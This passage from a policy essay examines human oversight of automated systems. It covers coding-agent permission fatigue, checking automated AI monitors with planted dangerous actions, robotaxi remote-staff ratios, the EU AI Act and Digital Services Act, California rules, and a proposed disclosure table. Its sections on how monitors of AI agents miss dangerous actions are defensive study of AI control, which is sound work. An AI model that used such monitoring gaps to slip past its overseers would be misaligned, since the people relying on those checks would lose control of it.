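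The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with approval by habit. But the decline happened within a single session, and a break might have restored their attention, as it did for Mackworth's observers. Much of the evidence for the separate claim of lasting skill loss comes from people who use AI to do their work, so delegating work, rather than reviewing it, may erode skill and thereby weaken oversight.

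Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorize, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests some adaptation, but nobody has shown that these users catch more faults.

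Their proposal to add friction needs care, because permission requests also add friction, and users responded by clicking through them or switching them off. Having to justify deleting a live database might make a developer think, but if she had to answer fifty such questions a day, she would probably start giving a standard answer.

### Who checks the checkers

One alternative is to rely more on software, which does not get tired. Auto mode was as reliable late in a session as at the start, and Bun's AI reviewers covered far more code than Sumner could have read. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that does not require judgment. But they argue that better tools are not enough, because a person still has to decide what the tools should look for and what to do when they fail.

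Automated checkers are also more likely to fail together than they might appear. Claude both wrote and reviewed the Bun port. Withholding the author's reasoning from the reviewers removed one source of bias, but if the model gets a feature of Rust wrong, every copy is likely to make the same mistake. The tests were a more independent check because they predated the port. Depending on one model also carries a practical risk, because a team loses both its author and its reviewers if the model becomes unavailable. *The Pulse* reports that when Gergely met Sumner, the model behind the port was unavailable because of US export controls.

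The number of people needed to check an automated checker depends mostly on the method they use. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the checker catches 89. An employee who examined 10,000 of the remaining actions at random, for 30 seconds each, would spend 83 hours and have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of the 11 dangerous actions the checker missed. If she did see one, she would probably approve it, unless she were better at reviewing actions than the testers.

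Planting dangerous actions is far more efficient. With 400 of them, the company could estimate the checker's miss rate to within about three percentage points. If each took half an hour to devise, the whole test would take one person five weeks, however many actions the agents performed each day. A small team could test a checker that protects thousands of users, but the team would need more people to investigate failures and write new tests whenever the agents changed.

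Planted tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Finding others requires real cases, which are scarce. Anthropic drew its 52 real cases partly from sessions in which an employee had refused an action. Software now makes most of the decisions about whether to allow an action for its staff, so fewer employees will have the chance to refuse one, and the company will have to find more of its future cases another way.

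## Laws on human oversight, staffing and disclosure

Companies set most of the staffing levels and checks in the earlier cases themselves. Lawmakers who have intervened have mainly tried to set the number of staff per machine, require competent overseers, or make companies publish information about who does the work. The main examples are China's guidance on driverless taxis, the EU AI Act and the EU Digital Services Act. In the United States, California and Texas tightened their rules for driverless vehicles in 2026.

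### China's ratio of one to three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let a taxi company supervise its cars from a distance if the ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles is "no less than 1:3," so one officer can cover at most three cars. The cars must be fully autonomous and stay in designated areas, and the city government must approve. Taxis that are only conditionally or highly autonomous need a safety officer on board.

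Read literally, this rules out remote supervision for nearly every robotaxi now in service, because "highly autonomous" is the Chinese term for level 4, the level Waymo claims for its cars. City rules differ. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, a draft regulation from Shanghai's industry authority, would allow tests and demonstrations of highly autonomous cars with no safety officer inside. Companies would in principle start with one remote officer per car and could apply to go as low as one for every three cars. Shenzhen's revised law, which 深圳市人民政府 (2026) published in June, lets highly autonomous cars run without a driver in areas that the traffic police designate, and sets no staffing ratio.

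At least one Chinese operator has reported a ratio of one remote assistant to 20 vehicles. That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines unless the figure describes how many vehicles an assistant could handle, or unless assistants and safety officers do different jobs. 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025), an explanatory note from the ministry's research academy, describes a draft standard under which a remote safety officer watches the car and its surroundings throughout normal operation. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, look only when a car requests help. According to the note, nobody had yet settled how remote safety officers should work, more than a year after the ministry set staffing levels for them.

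A ratio of one officer to three cars is expensive. If all 3,000 of its cars had been running in February 2026, Waymo would have needed 1,000 officers on duty, about 14 times the 70 assistants it had, and roughly 5,000 employees to cover all shifts. The ratio may also be stricter than monitoring requires, since people in the British experiment did better with five to seven simulated vehicles than with three.

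The expense of assigning fewer cars to each officer provides the most protection when many cars fail together. Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026) reports that a system failure at Baidu, which runs a large robotaxi service, stalled nearly 100 cars in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. If each car needed five minutes of help, officers with three cars each could clear them all in 15 minutes, while officers with 20 each would take 100 minutes. Neither group could help if the failure also cut the remote connection.

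An inspector can check a ratio by counting people and cars, which is an advantage over vaguer rules. But the count does not show what the officers can see or whether they are awake. The ministry's guidelines partly address this by requiring that officers be able to take control in an emergency and that companies retrain them after software changes. A fixed ratio also stays the same however often the cars need help, so it does not let a company employ fewer officers if it halves its intervention rate or require it to hire more if its cars get worse.

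The guidelines are still a trial version, and the translators at Georgetown University had found no final version by October 2025. Meanwhile, China is tightening its rules for the vehicles themselves. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) describes a mandatory national standard that takes effect on July 1, 2027.

### Competent people under the EU AI Act

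The EU AI Act puts its main oversight duties on what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

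- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

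These duties match the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight fairly well, except that neither article sets a staffing level or a minimum time per decision. An employer could assign one trained recruiter, with full authority to overrule the software, to 5,000 applications a day, leaving her less than six seconds for each. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, but could not cite a specific limit in the law.

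The Act comes closest to setting a staffing number in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border work. The rule sets no minimum time for each person's review.

The Act does let providers set limits case by case. Providers must describe the oversight measures in their instructions, and deployers must follow those instructions, so a provider could specify how many cases one reviewer may handle in an hour. It has little commercial reason to do so, because a low limit makes its product more expensive to use.

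Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles would have applied to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026, and to AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, neither article applies in December 2026. Even when they do apply, they will cover few of the systems described in earlier sections. The Act exempts military AI, leaves road vehicles mostly to separate vehicle-approval laws, and does not list content moderation as a high-risk use.

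### Publication under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act lets platforms decide how many moderators to employ but makes the largest ones report the number. Article 42 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every six months, they must publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. They must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each language. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

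Without the reporting requirement, outsiders would not know that TikTok cut its number of EU moderators by 41 percent. The breakdown by language also prevents a platform from using a large English-speaking staff to hide that it has almost no moderators who read Maltese.

But Article 42 covers who the moderators are, not how much work each of them does. Two platforms could each report 50 Slovenian speakers, with one giving them 100 posts a day and the other 1,000. Their reports would differ only in the error rates, if at all, and each platform calculates those in its own way.

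A separate article of the Act comes closer to requiring oversight. When a user complains about a moderation decision, the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Like the AI Act, the article sets no minimum time for supervision.

### American rules on driverless vehicles

On March 31, 2026, Senator Markey asked NHTSA, the federal regulator, to investigate remote assistance after seven companies refused to tell him how often it happens. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) also announced plans for a bill on where remote assistants may work, what qualifications they need, how much transmission delay is acceptable and what companies must report. The listed provisions did not cover the number of assistants per vehicle.

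States have moved faster. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes the state's new requirements for licensing and emergency response plans, introduced after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted much more detailed regulations on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarizes them but mentions no staffing ratio.

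California now regulates both remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must train them and tell the DMV about them. Both must be able to immobilize the car and bring it to a controlled stop, a power that Sterz and colleagues would count toward oversight. Both need a valid driver's license, but the DMV has confirmed that foreign licenses qualify, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit, although taxi drivers do.

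The rule most likely to affect staffing has, since July 1, 2026, required that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call. If all 31 calls had come in one hour and each had taken five minutes, three people could have handled that much work on average, but by the Erlang C formula about 70 percent of callers would have waited longer than 30 seconds. With seven people, about 1 percent would have. A time limit like this makes a company staff for its worst hours without the state having to guess the right staffing ratio. However, it protects only the callers, and a company could meet it by moving people away from handling the cars' requests.

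The new reporting duties have a larger gap. Companies must report "vehicle immobilization," defined as a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. If a car waits ten minutes for an assistant's advice and then drives on, the company does not have to report the stop. The new reports would have left out about 96 percent of Waymo's long stops in the blackout, including those in which a car was waiting for a person to answer.

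The DMV can now also reduce a company's fleet, hours or area as a milder penalty than suspending its permit. It could use this power to limit a fleet to the number of cars that the remote staff can serve in an emergency, provided it knew how many staff there were.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice, and add biases of their own. A government agency can nevertheless adopt a faulty algorithm and present the human reviewer as the safeguard, so the requirement legitimizes a system that the agency might otherwise have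 had to fix or abandon.

Green wants to put the burden of proof on agencies. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

The coding-agent experiment supports his first point, since the testers' approvals of dangerous commands would have counted as oversight under a law that merely required human approval. But people do much better at some tasks, so the evidence supports testing each arrangement more than concluding that oversight fails in general.

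Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but argue that designers can do better if they stop thinking of oversight as one person at a screen. They divide oversight into correcting individual outputs in real time, examining the system's behavior over weeks, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns of error, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. An error that the radiologist misses may still show up in a monthly review, but too late to help that patient. Later review also cannot stop a weapon or a car that is about to hit someone.

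The framework also divides a reviewer's job into parts that can fail separately. The reviewer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. In Uruzgan, for example, the analysts' warning about the convoy's direction failed at the last step because they could not reach the ground commander directly.

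Gaube and her co-authors turned these ideas into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches could have the same weakness. The trials show that the template helps people find flaws on paper, but not that it reduces harm, which is how the researchers define effectiveness. The researchers also acknowledge that compliance is hard to test.

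Green's demand for proof is practical where an institution can plant known errors in realistic work. The sample has to be fairly large, because reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors could still plausibly be missing one in ten errors overall. Lowering that figure to one in a hundred takes about 300 planted errors with no misses. A test before deployment also can't detect habits reviewers form after months of mostly correct output, so the institution would have to repeat it.

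A strict version of Green's rule could block a useful system. Suppose software makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases, the staff it would replace make them in 5 percent, and tests show that human reviewers catch almost none of the software's mistakes. Rejecting the software would mean three more mistakes in every hundred cases. Under Green's proposal, the agency could still argue for the software, but would have to rely on the 2 percent error rate and could not claim that a reviewer would catch its mistakes.

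### The moral crumple zone

A law that assigns a person to oversee a machine also creates someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers. She calls the operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

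The legal outcome of the Tempe crash partly fits her description. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last person who could have prevented the death and the only one prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges for the decisions that had left her alone and largely unsupervised.

But Vasquez had more control than Elish's idea assumes. She could brake and steer, and she chose to watch television. Uber also faced some consequences, as it reached a civil settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks. The case is good evidence that criminal blame can be one-sided, but weaker evidence that the operator was blameless.

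Shenzhen's law sets out in advance who is liable when an autonomous car causes an accident. In a conditionally autonomous car, the driver must keep watching the road while the system drives, and owes compensation if the car causes an accident in that mode. In a highly or fully autonomous car, the owner or manager owes it. Whoever pays can then claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm.

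For a robotaxi, this puts the cost on the company that decides how many remote staff to hire, where it is most useful. For the conditionally autonomous car, it comes close to writing Elish's crumple zone into law. The driver does dull monitoring work that people do badly, pays first when something goes wrong, and must then prove a defect in software that the manufacturer understands far better.

### Human control in diplomacy

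Governments' promises about human control of weapons are even less detailed. On November 21, 2026, countries at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the countries have not decided whether it will be binding.

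That same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. In China's account of the talks, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), AI should remain "always under human control." Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

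Neither the UN decision nor these statements specify how many people must take part, what they must know or how long they must spend on each decision, so even an officer who approves 80 targets an hour would count as involved in every one. The Geneva drafters could at least require armies to log how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target. Armies will resist publishing these logs in wartime, but investigators could use them afterwards.

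### What a useful disclosure would contain

None of the laws described above requires a company to report how many seconds of human attention a decision gets. A disclosure based on the five measures would include this number and make the other figures harder to manipulate.

| Measure | What to publish | What this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Employees and contractors by job, with those who can stop or correct the system listed separately | Outsourced labor, and support staff presented as overseers |
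| People on duty | The average and the minimum for each hour of the day, with the number of machines or tasks running | Thin night and weekend shifts |
| Intervention rate | Requests and human actions per mile, hour or item, with totals and a fixed definition | Interventions that a narrow definition leaves out, as at Presto |
| Share of decisions touched | Separate shares for decisions that people saw, approved and changed | Approval that almost never changes anything |
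| Seconds per decision | The median and the fastest tenth, from system logs | Rushed reviews that an average conceals |

Readers can check the figures against one another if a company publishes them together. Suppose a robotaxi company reports 70 assistants on duty, 12,000 requests an hour and 15 seconds of attention per request. The requests would occupy 12,000 × 15 ÷ 3,600 = 50 people, or 71 percent of the assistants' time, which is plausible. At 40 seconds per request, the work would need 133 people, so at least one reported figure would have to be wrong.

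The company should also publish these figures for its worst hour of the quarter, along with the longest time a request waited. In an hour with twice as many requests, the same 70 assistants would have enough work for 100 people. A fire department most needs to know the worst-hour figures, which a quarterly average would not show.

The disclosure should include the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught, because staffing figures don't measure whether reviewers notice faults. The company should also report how it chose the errors and whether reviewers knew they were being tested, since it could otherwise get a high score by planting obvious errors.

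Companies will object that some of this is a trade secret, as Waymo told Markey, or that publishing it would help attackers strike when the fewest staff are working. The security objection is reasonable for live staffing levels but much weaker for figures that are three months old. A company could give the hourly data to a regulator in confidence and publish the quarterly summary. To catch false figures, the regulator would need access to the raw logs and the power to visit the control room unannounced and count the staff.
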